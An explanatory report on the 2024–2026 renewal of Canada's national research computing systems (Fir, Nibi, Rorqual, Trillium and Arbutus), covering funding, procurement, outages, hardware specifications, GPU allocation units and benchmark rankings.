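# Canada's national research supercomputers and their 2024–2025 renewal: Fir, Nibi, Rorqual, Trillium and Arbutus

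## Canada's shared research computers and the sites that host them

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (the Alliance) is a federally funded non-profit that coordinates the large shared computers that academics across Canada use to run simulations, analyse data and train AI models. Five universities, known as national host sites, own and run the machines: Simon Fraser University and the University of Victoria in British Columbia, the University of Waterloo and the University of Toronto in Ontario, and McGill University in Quebec, which works with the non-profit Calcul Québec. Researchers use the computers for free but have to queue for time on them.

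By 2024 most of this equipment was old. In a renewal that ran from the winter of 2024–25 into early 2026, the Alliance and the host sites replaced nearly 80% of it. They installed four new clusters, Fir, Nibi, Rorqual and Trillium, and rebuilt the Arbutus cloud. All four clusters contain Nvidia H100 processors, which are far better suited to AI training than most of the hardware they replaced. The benefit to Canadian researchers depends on how the universities and the Alliance allocate the machines, as well as on how fast the machines are.

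### From Compute Canada to the Alliance

The federal government set up the Alliance in 2019 to simplify a system in which five organisations divided responsibility for the country's research network, supercomputers, research software and data management. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), which funds the Alliance, described the resulting gaps and overlaps in its *Evaluation of the Digital Research Infrastructure (DRI) Strategy* (2024). Two of the five dealt with supercomputers: Compute Canada, which coordinated the national service, and the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which funds research equipment. CANARIE, an older non-profit, kept the network, and the Alliance took over everything else.

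Compute Canada ceased operations on 31 March 2022, and the Alliance took over coordination and funding the next day. The handover was meant to change little for users, and Compute Canada's closing message, which Calcul Québec published as *Transition to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada* (2022), promised that the same support staff would carry on. They remained employed by their universities, and the Alliance agreed to pay for part of their national work through service agreements. People interviewed by ISED thought that in its first few years the Alliance had kept existing services going but added little to them, partly because the handover took so much of its effort.

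The Alliance now supports more than 120 member institutions and 26,000 researchers, with over 230 support staff across the country. It sets national policy, distributes federal money and runs the yearly competition for computing time. Five regional bodies operate between it and the universities: the BC DRI Group, Prairies DRI, Compute Ontario, Calcul Québec and ACENET, which covers the four Atlantic provinces. They coordinate support in their regions and deal with provincial governments. Ontario, for instance, gave Compute Ontario (2022) more responsibility for financial oversight and budget approval. The two western bodies are the newest and replaced WestGrid, which closed in April 2022.

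Host universities legally own most of the equipment, and each decides how to dispose of it, according to the Alliance's *Infrastructure renewal* page. In Toronto, the federal and Ontario governments fund the cluster, the University of Toronto owns it, and SciNet, the university's supercomputing group, operates it with a team of 18, according to *Inside the GTA facility housing one of Canada’s most powerful supercomputers* (Scott, 2026). Quebec's arrangement involves more institutions. McGill is the host site, Calcul Québec runs the systems on behalf of the province's universities, and the computers are in a building of the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal.

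Researchers don't have to use the nearest machine. Scott reports that users of Toronto's cluster come from universities as far apart as the University of Victoria and Memorial University of Newfoundland. The host sites are separate from a newer Distributed Storage and Compute Grid, which Western University is building with six other institutions (Western University, 2026). Of those six, only McGill is also a national host site.

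### Clusters, clouds and the units of computing time

A cluster consists of many computers, called nodes, joined by a fast network. To use one, a researcher submits a job, which is a program together with a list of the processors, memory and hours it needs. Software called a scheduler then decides when and where the job runs. A research cloud instead gives a research group virtual machines, which behave like ordinary computers. They can stay on for months, so the cloud suits databases and websites that other scientists need to reach at any hour.

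The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor found in every computer. A modern CPU has many cores, each able to run its own stream of instructions. The Alliance awards CPU time in core-years, and one core-year is the use of one core for one year. An award of 200 core-years could mean 200 cores running all year or 2,400 running for a month. A job's memory also affects how many cores it counts as using. On the old Cedar and Graham clusters, each core came with 4 GB of memory, so a job that asked for one core and 8 GB counted as two cores, because no one else could use the second core even though it sat idle.

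A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs many similar calculations at once, which is most of what training an AI model requires. Until its 2023 competition, the Alliance treated all GPUs as equal, although some were many times faster than others. In 2024 it introduced the reference GPU unit (RGU), which weights each GPU model by performance. An RGU-year is one RGU for one year.

The Alliance's *Allocations and compute scheduling* page gives the method. The yardstick is Nvidia's A100 with 40 GB of memory, which the Alliance sets at 4.0 RGU. Every other model gets three scores relative to it: speed with 32-bit numbers (FP32), speed with the shorter and less precise 16-bit numbers that AI work typically uses (FP16), and memory. The formula is then

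RGU = 1.6 × FP32 score + 1.6 × FP16 score + 0.8 × memory score.

For the H100, this is 1.6 × 3.44 + 1.6 × 3.17 + 0.8 × 2.0, or about 12.2. The two speeds have equal weight because roughly half of the Alliance's users depend mainly on one and half on the other.

| GPU model | FP32 score | FP16 score | Memory score | RGU | National clusters with this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 80 GB | 3.44 | 3.17 | 2.0 | 12.2 | Fir, Nibi, Rorqual, Trillium |
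| A100, 80 GB | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 4.8 | Graham |
| A100, 40 GB | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 4.0 | Narval |
| V100, 32 GB | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 2.6 | Cedar, Graham, Mist |
| V100, 16 GB | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 2.2 | Béluga, Graham |
| T4, 16 GB | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.4 | 1.3 | Graham |
| P100, 16 GB | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 1.1 | Cedar |
| P100, 12 GB | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Cedar, Graham |

The RGU is a compromise, and a total in RGUs understates what the new GPUs add for AI training, at least on paper. An H100 counts as 12 of the smaller P100s, but its score on 16-bit arithmetic is about a hundred times higher. It counts as around five V100s but is about eight times as fast on 16-bit arithmetic. For a group whose code uses only 32-bit numbers, the RGU overstates the gain, because an H100 is about seven times as fast as a P100 but uses 12 times as much of the group's share.

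The number of GPUs is a misleading measure of computing capacity. Sergey Mashchenko of SHARCNET, an Ontario research computing consortium, warned users in a November 2024 webinar that the number of GPUs would fall from 3,200 to 2,100 while their total computing power grew 3.5 times. Many jobs are too small to keep an H100 busy, so the Alliance lets users request a fixed fraction of one, called a GPU slice. The smallest slice available in the 2025 competition counts as 1.7 reference GPU units (RGU).

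### The old systems and their successors

Cedar, Graham and Béluga were general-purpose clusters with several kinds of node, some of which had GPUs. Niagara, in Toronto, was intended for large parallel programs that use 1,040 cores or more at once, and its nodes were all alike and had no GPUs. Alongside it was Mist, a small GPU cluster of 54 nodes with four V100s each. Arbutus, in Victoria, remains the main research cloud.

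| Old system | Host site | Opened | GPUs | Successor | End of the old system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Simon Fraser | 2017 | P100, V100 | Fir | 12 September 2025 |
| Graham | Waterloo | 2017 | P100, V100, T4, A100 | Nibi | 1 September 2025 |
| Béluga | McGill with Calcul Québec | 2019 | V100 | Rorqual | Computing stopped when Rorqual arrived; data access due to end 20 June 2026 |
| Niagara | Toronto | 2018 | None | Trillium | 30 September 2025 |
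| Mist | Toronto | 2019 | V100 | Trillium | 16 September 2025 |
| Arbutus (cloud) | Victoria | 2016 | Virtual GPUs | Arbutus (renewed) | Users due to move by 31 August 2026 |

Counts of the old GPUs vary, so growth rates from the old systems to the new ones differ noticeably depending on which count is used. In its *2023 Resource Allocations Competition Results* (2023), the Alliance counted 1,014 available GPUs on Cedar, 343 on Graham and 688 on Béluga. For March of the same year, ISED listed 1,352 on Cedar, 540 on Graham and none on Béluga.

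These machines were replaced because they were old. ISED estimates that a high-performance system usually stays competitive and cost-effective for three to five years, but Cedar and Graham had run for eight by the time they shut down. In 2024, ISED warned that close to 80% of the national clusters and community cloud needed immediate renewal to avoid major disruption of service. The cloud's capacity had already fallen from 62,549 virtual CPUs in the 2022 competition to 56,405 in the 2023 competition, which the Alliance blamed on ageing equipment. Demand had been growing, with GPU use on the national systems rising from 58 GPU-years in 2012 to 1,300 in 2019.

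The name Arbutus can be confusing in lists of the renewal because it refers to both the old and new systems. The new system has new hardware but keeps the same cloud interface, apart from a stricter login. Users had to move their own virtual machines to it. The changes differed for the smaller clouds attached to other sites, and Béluga's cloud stayed in service after the Béluga cluster shut down.

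### Narval, the cluster that stayed

Narval was not part of the renewal because it was too new to replace. It opened in October 2021, in the same Montreal building as Béluga. The Alliance's *Narval* page lists 1,181 CPU nodes with 64 cores each. Most have about 250 GB of memory, but 33 have 2 TB and three have 4 TB for unusually large problems. Another 159 nodes have four 40 GB A100 GPUs each, for a total of 636.

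Narval's 636 A100 GPUs, at 4.0 RGU each, are worth 2,544 RGU, or roughly 209 H100s. The A100 is the only GPU older than the H100 that researchers can still compete for on the national clusters. The four A100s in a node share a fast direct link, so a model too large for one card's 40 GB of memory can spread across several. Narval also offers slices of an A100 for smaller jobs.

Narval remains part of the national service in late 2026. The Alliance's *RAC available resources* page listed its CPUs and GPUs as available alongside the new clusters in the 2026–27 competition, and Calcul Québec's *User portal* for the cluster was still online in August 2026. Narval turned five in October, the upper end of the working life that ISED considers normal, so the need to replace it is already foreseeable.

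### Two ways to get computing time

By default, every research group with an active account can use the clusters opportunistically, submitting CPU and GPU jobs at the lowest priority with no application and no guaranteed amount. According to the Alliance's *Rapid Access Service* page, most groups meet their CPU needs this way. In 2023, the Alliance aimed to leave about 20% of its resources for people without competition awards. Opportunistic use works best for groups that always keep jobs in the queue, tolerate long waits and request little at once, because the scheduler can fit short jobs on a few cores into gaps too small for large ones. Training a big model on several GPUs for days is among the jobs least suited to it.

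Groups that need more can enter the Resource Allocation Competition, which the Alliance holds every autumn for time starting the following April. Only faculty members may apply. The Alliance's *RAC application guide* for the latest completed round set a minimum request on each cluster of 200 core-years of CPU time or 25 RGU-years of GPU time. The GPU minimum is slightly more than two H100s running all year. The CPU minimum was only 50 core-years in 2023, so some groups that could once have applied must now rely on opportunistic use.

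Each new application goes through two reviews. Technical staff check whether the program runs efficiently and suits the cluster, and academics on one of ten subject committees score the proposal. Under the current guide, these reviewers base their assessment on what the project will do, whether it needs the resources it requests and whether it will use them well, "and not on why it is important". In 2023 the criteria still included scientific excellence. After the reviews, the Alliance scales requests down according to score and available capacity.

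A compute award is a target share of a cluster, as SHARCNET explained in *What exactly is a Resource Allocation Competition (RAC) Compute Award?* (2025), so a winning group does not receive its own machine. The scheduler compares the group's recent use with that target and raises or lowers the priority of its next jobs accordingly. A group can exceed its share when the cluster is quiet, but its later jobs will then have lower priority. A group that saves its computing for the last month will probably fall short of its target.

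The Alliance may also move an award to another cluster, keeping the number of RGUs constant rather than the number of GPUs. For example, an award of 13 A100s for a year on Narval is 52 RGU-years, which equals a little over four H100s for a year on one of the new clusters.

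## Funding, purchasing and installation records

The renewal began as part of a $450 million proposal that the Alliance sent ISED on 30 September 2022, covering the two fiscal years from April 2023 to March 2025. (All sums are in Canadian dollars.) In March 2023 ISED approved up to $228.3 million, about half. It agreed to pay for replacing old computers but did not fund five other proposals, including a national training strategy and long-term funding for research software, according to the Alliance's *ISED approves funding for digital research infrastructure (DRI) initiatives* (2023).

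### The 2023 decision and its conditions

The largest item was $120,569,000 to renew the computers at the host sites and run a pilot project in commercial cloud computing, which ISED had told the Alliance to develop alongside the universities' own clouds. Another $8,188,392 was to raise the Montreal data centre's electrical supply to 5 megawatts. New equipment and the power to run it therefore made up a little over half of the $228.3 million. Up to $88 million was for existing operations and staff.

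In *DRI Investments for 2023-25*, the Alliance called the renewal "node-for-node" replacement. Host sites were to replace ageing nodes and old storage to keep the service running, and any growth in capacity would come from the new nodes being faster. When it announced Simon Fraser's grant in *The Alliance awards $50M+ to Simon Fraser University* (2024), the Alliance at first promised only that the new system would "match or exceed" Cedar. Four months later its chief executive, George Ross, expected national capacity to at least double, and by the following spring the Alliance was promising two to three times the existing capacity in its *ARC refresh spring update*. It made all these forecasts before any of the new clusters had opened.

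ISED attached conditions to both sums. For the computers, it required an updated plan and a framework for selecting projects. For the power upgrade, it required an agreement with the École de technologie supérieure, whose building houses the Montreal machines. It also required matching funds for both from provinces, universities, companies or other partners.

According to its *2025–2026 Corporate Plan*, the Alliance signs a funding agreement only after the recipient has secured matching money. A province that hesitated could therefore delay its own site's upgrade, and the Alliance lists missing provincial money among its risks. The matching ratio for hardware seems to have been one to one. The Alliance's 2025–26 budget for the last of the infrastructure money includes $3,037,000 in federal funds and the same amount from other sources. Smaller projects in the same funding round needed proportionally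 less matching money. The University of Alberta, for example, received $237,000 for a data-planning tool and had to add $158,000.

The process left little time to buy and install the equipment. ISED and the Alliance signed their funding agreements in June 2023, and the Alliance made most of its awards to the host sites by March 2024, but the sites did not issue their calls for tenders until 2024. The Alliance spent $23.0 million on digital research infrastructure programs in 2023–24 and $153.5 million in 2024–25, according to the audited accounts in its *Annual Report 2024–25*.

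### What each site received

Governments announced the site grants in two rounds, for British Columbia in June 2024 and for Ontario and Quebec that October.

| Site and project | Federal ($ million) | Provincial ($ million) | Partners ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Fraser, Fir | 41.5 | 24.6 | Over 15, in kind | Over 81 |
| Toronto, Trillium | 26.2 | 26.2 | None announced | 52.4 |
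| Waterloo, Nibi | 21.8 | 21.2 | None announced | 43.0 |
| McGill, Rorqual | 19.4 | 19.4 | None announced | 38.7 |
| McGill, power upgrade | 7.2 | 7.2 | None announced | 14.4 |
| Victoria, Arbutus | 10.3 | 6.1 | None announced | 16.4 |
| All sites (from unrounded figures) | 126.4 | 104.6 | Over 15 | Over 246 |

SFU News' *SFU awarded $80 million to upgrade supercomputing facility* (2024) gives Simon Fraser's federal share as $40,946,000, but the Alliance's announcement on the same day gives $41,525,000. The difference is $579,000, which the Alliance's annual report lists as a separate award made in 2024–25. The university's headline total of "more than $80 million" also includes over $15 million in goods or services from partners. When Fir opened, the Alliance listed only the federal and provincial money, about $65.5 million.

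Waterloo's provincial share was $21.2 million, calculated by subtracting Toronto's $26.2 million from the $47.4 million total for renewing research computers that the province gave in *Ontario investing 92 million to support made in Ontario research and innovation*. Adding the federal grant gives $43 million, the total that the University of Waterloo announced in *Graham Data Centre receives renewed funding*. The newsletter Research Money reported the provincial share unclearly, as "nearly more than $21 million", in *The Short Report* (2024).

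McGill received funding for Rorqual and for a power upgrade. The Alliance announced $19.35 million for Rorqual in *The Alliance and the Government of Quebec award $38.7M to McGill University* (2024), and Quebec matched it. In *Des infrastructures de recherche et d'innovation de haute performance* (2024), Quebec's Cabinet du ministre délégué à l'Économie reports that the province gave another $7,187,500 for the power upgrade. The Alliance's awards to McGill total $26,537,500, which leaves $7,187,500 in federal money for the upgrade, the same amount Quebec gave for it.

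Ontario and Quebec matched the federal money almost dollar for dollar, but British Columbia contributed only about 60 cents per federal dollar. At Simon Fraser, the partners' contributions covered most of the difference. At Victoria, the announced funding was $4.1 million short of an equal match. The university still gave the total as $16.4 million after finishing the upgrade.

The Alliance says the renewal cost $258 million but does not break down the total. The announced federal and provincial grants add up to $231 million, or about $246 million with contributions from Simon Fraser's partners, which leaves roughly $12 million unexplained. The Alliance may have doubled the amounts ISED approved in March 2023, $120.6 million for computers and $8.2 million for power, which would give about $258 million. If so, the figure is the planned budget with full matching, and the host sites may have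 received less.

These totals are a poor guide to computing capacity. The grants also paid for storage, cloud equipment and cooling, so dividing a site's grant by its number of GPUs would not give the price of a GPU.

### Purchasing and suppliers

Each host site ran its own competitive purchase within its share of the budget, but the sites collaborated on the method. McGill designed a two-stage tender that the others adapted, and seven calls for tenders followed, according to the university's *McGill's Rorqual Project*. McGill assessed the quality of bids partly to reduce cybersecurity risks. It also included electricity use in the cost, which favoured efficient machines, and set requirements for suppliers' social responsibility and environmental certification.

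McGill chose Dell Canada to supply Rorqual's CPUs and GPUs. It reports paying 39% less per unit of performance than in earlier cluster purchases, and credits both competition between bidders and better technology. The figure is weak evidence that the tender itself saved money, because newer processors usually cost less per unit of performance anyway and McGill does not separate the two effects. It also does not specify the performance measure, the earlier clusters or the contract price.

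The known suppliers differ from site to site:

| System | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| Fir | Lenovo, DDN (storage) and Vertiv |
| Nibi | Hypertec (builder), VAST Data (storage) and Nokia (network) |
| Rorqual | Dell Canada and CDW Canada |

The European research network GÉANT names Fir's three suppliers as technology partners. Hypertec is a Montreal company, and Nokia says that Hypertec's immersion cooling, in which servers sit in liquid, was one of the project's main attractions. The Alliance's documentation for Rorqual lists CDW Canada as well as Dell. The University of Toronto's grant announcement, *U of T receives $52 million to upgrade SciNet supercomputer*, names no supplier for Trillium. For Arbutus, the University of Victoria's *UVic’s upgraded cloud computing site drives Canadian research and data sovereignty* mentions only Intel, which makes the processors.

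### Old clusters at reduced capacity

The new machines went into data centres that were already short of space and electricity. To make room, the host sites had to switch off part of the old equipment months before its replacement was ready. They also had to rebuild power and cooling systems, which meant shutting whole clusters down. The Alliance logged the interruptions in *Infrastructure renewal completed events*:

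| Cluster | Main complete shutdowns | Periods of reduced capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Graham | 7 December 2024 to 24 February 2025 | About 25% from 25 February to 1 September 2025 |
| Cedar | 13–21 January, 31 March–2 April and 16 June–1 July 2025 | About 70% from 22 January to 11 August 2025 |
| Niagara | Single days in November 2024 and January 2025 | About 50% from 6 January 2025, then less in stages until 30 September |
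| Mist | Single days in November 2024 and January 2025 | About 35% from 6 January to 16 September 2025 |
| Béluga | 13 January to 14 February 2025, then three electrical outages from April to June | None listed |
| Narval | Three electrical outages from April to June 2025 | About 50%, later 30%, for parts of 13 January to 14 February 2025 |

The worst period was 13 to 21 January 2025, when Cedar, Graham and Béluga were shut down, Narval and Niagara were running at about half capacity, and Mist at about a third. The Alliance had warned that several systems might be offline at once because delivery schedules and funding deadlines left the sites little choice.

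Some shutdowns lasted longer than planned. Waterloo closed its data centre for renovations in December 2024 and planned to reopen it on 3 January, but Graham stayed off for seven more weeks. Graham then came back at a quarter of its capacity, with tighter limits on how long jobs could run. Cedar's June outage lasted four days longer than scheduled after a cooling tower failed.

The Montreal data centre had almost reached its electrical limit, so Calcul Québec shut down all of Béluga and much of Narval, the one cluster not due for replacement, while it tested Rorqual. The power upgrade was to raise the supply from 2 to 5 megawatts with an extra transformer, a switchboard and more cooling units. The Alliance still described that work as upcoming in its report for the year to March 2025.

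### Planned and actual opening dates

By early 2025 the host sites had installed the hardware and were testing it. But most of the clusters opened later than first planned, and the Arbutus cloud much later.

| System | Earlier targets | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| Rorqual | July 2025 | Launch announced 18 June 2025 |
| Nibi | Spring 2025, then 1 July | 31 July 2025 |
| Trillium | Spring 2025, then July | 7 August 2025 |
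| Fir | April 2025, then July | 11 August 2025 |
| Arbutus (renewed) | July 2025 | 7 April 2026 |

The July target is from the Alliance's annual report, which covered all five systems. Only Rorqual beat that target, and Calcul Québec's *Rorqual* (2025) announced that the cluster was already available to researchers across Canada. Nibi's two targets and its opening date appear in an earlier and a later version of the Alliance's *Nibi* page. BIV's *SFU's $80m supercomputer upgrade set to boost Canadian business* reported the April target for Fir. The Alliance had said Cedar would run at 70% until Fir entered service, and it ended that restriction on 11 August.

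A cluster's opening date marks when users gain access, which can be before it runs at full capacity. Two weeks after Fir opened, Simon Fraser took some of the cluster's nodes offline to commission new cooling equipment, and capacity stayed reduced until 5 September. Later that month, the Alliance declared Fir fully operational, in *Supercomputer 'Fir' now fully operational, boosting national research*.

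Arbutus users moved to the new cloud in stages. It entered production in April 2026, nine months after the July 2025 target, and winners of the 2026–27 competition could use it first. Groups without an award had to request a place in a queue, and staff set up their accounts in batches. The old cloud kept running during the move, and existing awards remained valid there.

### Moving data and waiting for awards

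Moving stored files was easiest for users of Cedar and Graham, because Simon Fraser and Waterloo transferred the main file systems to new storage while the old clusters were still in service. Fir and Nibi then used the same files. Béluga users had to do more themselves. In January 2026, Calcul Québec cut their storage quotas so that they could only delete or archive data in the months before access ended.

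Backups were also interrupted in the summer of 2025, when Calcul Québec moved its tape storage to a new data centre. The backup service for Béluga and Narval stopped on 15 July and returned in late August. Older backups then became available again, but the service could not restore files created or changed between 15 July and 11 August. Users had to keep their own copies elsewhere.

The changeover also disrupted the competition for computing time. The Alliance kept the 2024 awards in force on each old cluster until that cluster closed, but decided to start the 2025 awards only when all the new clusters were in service. It warned researchers with awards in both years that they would be unable to use either for a while.

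Under that rule, the 2025 awards could not start before Fir opened on 11 August, more than four months after the usual start in April. Until then, award holders could use each new cluster only opportunistically as it opened.

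## Hardware specifications and benchmark tests

Together, the four new clusters have about 670,000 CPU cores and had roughly 1,500 H100 GPUs at launch. Fir has over two-fifths of the GPUs. Trillium has the most CPU cores and the fastest network, but the fewest GPUs. The table uses the Alliance's *Fir* and *Trillium* pages, the Alliance's specifications for Nibi, and Calcul Québec's specifications for Rorqual.

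| | Fir | Rorqual | Nibi | Trillium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cores in CPU nodes | 167,424 | 131,712 | 136,320 | 235,008 |
| H100s | 640 | 324, later 372 | 288 | 252 |
| H100s per node | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Network | InfiniBand NDR | InfiniBand, 200 Gbit/s | Ethernet, 200 Gbit/s | InfiniBand, 400 Gbit/s for CPU nodes and 800 for GPU nodes |
| Blocking between GPU nodes | 2:1 | Up to 5.7:1 | None between Nvidia nodes | None |
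| Storage | 51 petabytes, mostly disk | About 69 petabytes | 25 petabytes, all flash | 29 petabytes, all flash |
| Cooling | Liquid piped to the chips | Not specified | Servers immersed in liquid | Warm water piped to the chips |
| GPU slices | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The core counts include nodes with extra memory, so Nibi's total is slightly above the 134,400 that the Alliance advertises. Calcul Québec first listed 81 GPU nodes (324 H100s) for Rorqual, but by May 2026 it listed 93 nodes.

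Trillium's cooling water enters at 35 to 40 °C, warm enough for dry outdoor coolers to remove its heat without evaporating water. Cooling and other overheads add less than 3% to the electricity the computers use, and some of the waste heat warms nearby buildings. The whole cluster draws about 1,700 kilowatts, according to SciNet's *The Trillium supercomputer*.

Sources give three different GPU counts for Trillium. SciNet's page lists 252 GPUs in 63 nodes, but the Alliance's *Transition from Niagara to Trillium* lists 244 in 61 nodes. The guide also mentions a login node with four more GPUs, which brings its total to only 248, so SciNet may have put more nodes into service after the guide was written. The third count, 240, comes from the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. It lists 37,440 "cores" for Trillium's GPU section, a figure that seems to combine CPU cores with the 132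 processing units inside each H100. A node with 96 CPU cores and four H100s would then count as 624 cores, so the test would have run on 60 nodes, or 240 GPUs. The same arithmetic gives exactly 640 GPUs for Fir and 324 for Rorqual.

The renewed Arbutus cloud has 74 GPUs. The Alliance's *Arbutus* page lists 16 nodes with four H100s each and ten nodes with a single L40S, a smaller Nvidia GPU with 48 GB of memory. Each H100 has 94 GB. Before the renewal, Arbutus had 108 GPUs, 16,008 CPU cores and about 17 petabytes of storage, according to the Alliance's *Cloud resources*. It now has around 36,500 cores and 36 petabytes of storage, and its memory has roughly doubled. The University of Victoria says that over 1,200 research teams use the cloud and that its uses include AI inference, which means running trained models.

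### Links between GPUs and between nodes

Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model), so a model with 30 billion parameters needs at least 480 GB. One Nibi node has 640 GB of GPU memory and could hold it. A node on the other three clusters has 320 GB, so the job would need at least two nodes.

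GPUs communicate much faster within a node than between nodes. In all four clusters, the H100s in a node share NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection, which can carry about 450 gigabytes per second in each direction for each GPU. Trillium's network carries 800 gigabits per second to each GPU node, shared among four GPUs, or 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second for each GPU. If the published speeds for Rorqual and Nibi are for a whole node, each GPU gets 50 gigabits per second on Rorqual and 25 on Nibi.

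When several nodes each train a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on different parts of the data, they have to combine their corrections to the model after every step. At two bytes per parameter, these corrections take up 14 GB. Sending that once takes about 0.14 seconds at 800 gigabits per second and 0.56 seconds at 200. In practice, training software sends more data but reduces the delay by computing during the transfer. The slower network would slow training considerably if each step took one second, but only slightly if it took ten.

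Blocking reduces these speeds further when many nodes communicate at once. Nodes connect to switches in groups, and the links between groups often can't carry everything the nodes could send. With 2:1 blocking, as between Fir's GPU nodes, each node may get only half its full speed when all of them send data to other groups. On Rorqual the worst case is 34:6, which would cut 200 gigabits per second to about 35. Trillium's network has no blocking, so all nodes can communicate at full speed at once. Nibi's Nvidia nodes also have full bandwidth among themselves, although the cluster's wider network has 2:1 blocking.

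Trillium is therefore the best of the four for a single training job across dozens of nodes, even though Fir has two and a half times as many GPUs. But a job that fits in one node gains nothing from the better network. In *Migrating to the upgraded national systems*, Mashchenko (2025) notes that Nibi is the only cluster that switched from InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, to Ethernet. He warns that messages may take longer to arrive and advises users to test how well their programs scale. He lists the network speed of Nibi's GPU nodes as 400 gigabits per second, twice the Alliance's figure.

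The clusters also differ in local storage and internet access, which affect everyday AI work. Fir, Rorqual and Nibi have fast local drives in their GPU nodes, where a job can keep a copy of its training data. Trillium's nodes have none, so a job must read from shared storage or use some of the node's memory as a temporary disk. Jobs on Fir and Nibi can download models from the internet while they run. Trillium users have to download everything beforehand, as do Rorqual users unless they get an exception.

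Nibi also has six nodes with four AMD MI300A processors each. Each processor combines CPU cores and a GPU in one package with shared memory, so data doesn't have to be copied between them. Most AI researchers can't yet easily use these processors. Programs compiled for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, don't run on AMD GPUs, so developers have to rebuild them with ROCm, AMD's alternative. In May 2026, nine months after Nibi opened, the Alliance had only just begun to support the processors in its shared software collection. Users could install their own programs but had to reserve a whole node at a time.

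### Fewer GPUs with more power

According to Mashchenko, the total GPU capacity of the national clusters was to rise from about 6,000 RGU to 21,000, even though the number of GPUs fell by about a third. Average capacity per GPU was to rise from about 2 RGU to 10.

The new total of about 2,100 GPUs seems to include Narval's 636 A100s. Adding them to the 1,504 H100s gives 2,140 GPUs with a combined capacity of about 20,900 RGU, close to both of Mashchenko's totals. If his figures for the old systems also include Narval, the new clusters have more than five times the GPU capacity of the ones they replaced, up from about 3,500 RGU to 18,300.

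Large jobs benefit most from this exchange. A model that once needed many V100s may now fit on a few H100s, with less time lost to communication. Small jobs can lose out because there are fewer GPUs to run them on. Mashchenko reports that most GPU jobs did not fully use even a P100 or V100.

GPU slices reduce that waste. On Fir, Rorqual and Nibi, staff have divided the H100s in about half of the GPU nodes into three sizes of slice:

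| Slice | Share of an H100's computing power | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1/8 | 10 GB |
| Medium | 2/8 | 20 GB |
| Large | 3/8 | 40 GB |

One H100 could hold a large slice, a medium one and two small ones, and so run four jobs at once. Each job has its own memory and processing units, and other people's jobs can't slow it down. To use a slice, users only have to change the GPU name in their job script. These four slices use all 80 GB of memory but only seven-eighths of the computing power, and two large slices would use only three-quarters of it. Staff fix the sizes in advance, so small slices can sit empty while users wait for large ones.

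Nvidia also offers Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets several programs share a GPU without fixed divisions. Mashchenko thinks it may suit many users better because the programs can divide memory and computing power as needed. However, the programs must all belong to the same person, so MPS can help one researcher run many small experiments but doesn't let different researchers share a GPU.

Trillium offers only whole GPUs or whole nodes. SciNet intends it for programs that use at least 1,024 CPU cores or many GPUs, and dividing H100s into slices would leave fewer whole ones for those jobs. Researchers with small jobs can use slices on the other clusters.

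### How large a model Fir could train

A rough calculation shows how Fir compares with the computers behind leading AI models. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Large training runs reach only part of that peak, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-tuned one. If all 640 H100s worked on one model for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they would perform

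640 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ operations.

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, it processes. A month on Fir would therefore be enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 1.5 trillion tokens. That is close to the scale of Chinchilla, which DeepMind described in 2022.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Fir would need about 15 months of uninterrupted work to perform that many. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used around 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. At the same rate, Fir would need more than 60 years.

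Even the 30-day figure is optimistic for a shared cluster. No group gets all of Fir, and staff would first have to undo the slicing on about half of its GPU nodes. Fir also limits jobs to seven days, so a month-long training run would have to save its progress and restart several times. The blocking between GPU nodes could make 40% hard to reach with all 160 of them. More realistically, a group might win the competition's minimum GPU request, slightly more than two H100s for a year. On the same assumptions, it could perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations, or 4% of what all of Fir could do in a month. That is plenty for adapting an existing model or training a small one.

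### Linpack results

The TOP500 ranks computers by Linpack, a test in which they solve a very large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. Operators choose whether to take part and can enter sections of a cluster separately. The table gives scores in petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) and ranks from the November 2025 and June 2026 lists (TOP500, 2025, 2026).

| Section tested | Linpack score | Theoretical peak | November 2025 | June 2026 |
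|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir, GPU nodes | 19.96 | 33.32 | 87th | 105th |
| Trillium, CPU nodes | 12.55 | 19.17 | 142nd | 163rd |
| Trillium, GPU nodes | 9.49 | 16.52 | 175th | 197th |
| Nibi, CPU nodes | 8.62 | 10.32 | 186th | Below 200th |
| Rorqual, GPU nodes | 6.97 | 19.79 | 221st | Below 200th |

Fir entered the TOP500 list in 78th place in June 2025, and Rorqual first appeared at 192nd. Fir's score didn't change over the following year, but newer and larger machines overtook it.

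The November 2026 list included only 27 new systems, by far the fewest in the ranking's history (TOP500, 2026), so newcomers alone could not have pushed Fir below 132nd. The score needed to enter the list rose to 2.857 petaflops (翁, 2026), and all five Canadian scores in the table are well above that.

The same model of GPU had very different Linpack scores on different clusters. Trillium achieved about 40 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) per H100, Fir 31 and Rorqual 22. This is the order one would expect from their networks, but software tuning also affects Linpack scores and may explain part of the difference.

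Linpack is a poor guide to AI performance, mainly because it measures 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training rarely uses. An H100 is about 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, but that speed doesn't count towards its Linpack score. Trillium's CPU nodes rank above its GPU nodes, although an AI researcher would almost always choose the GPUs. Nibi's entry excludes its 288 H100s. LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the ranking since June 2026, has no GPUs or other accelerators. The TOP500 organisers also publish results for HPL-MxP, a related test that allows less precise arithmetic, but it still measures how fast a computer solves equations rather than how fast it trains a neural network.

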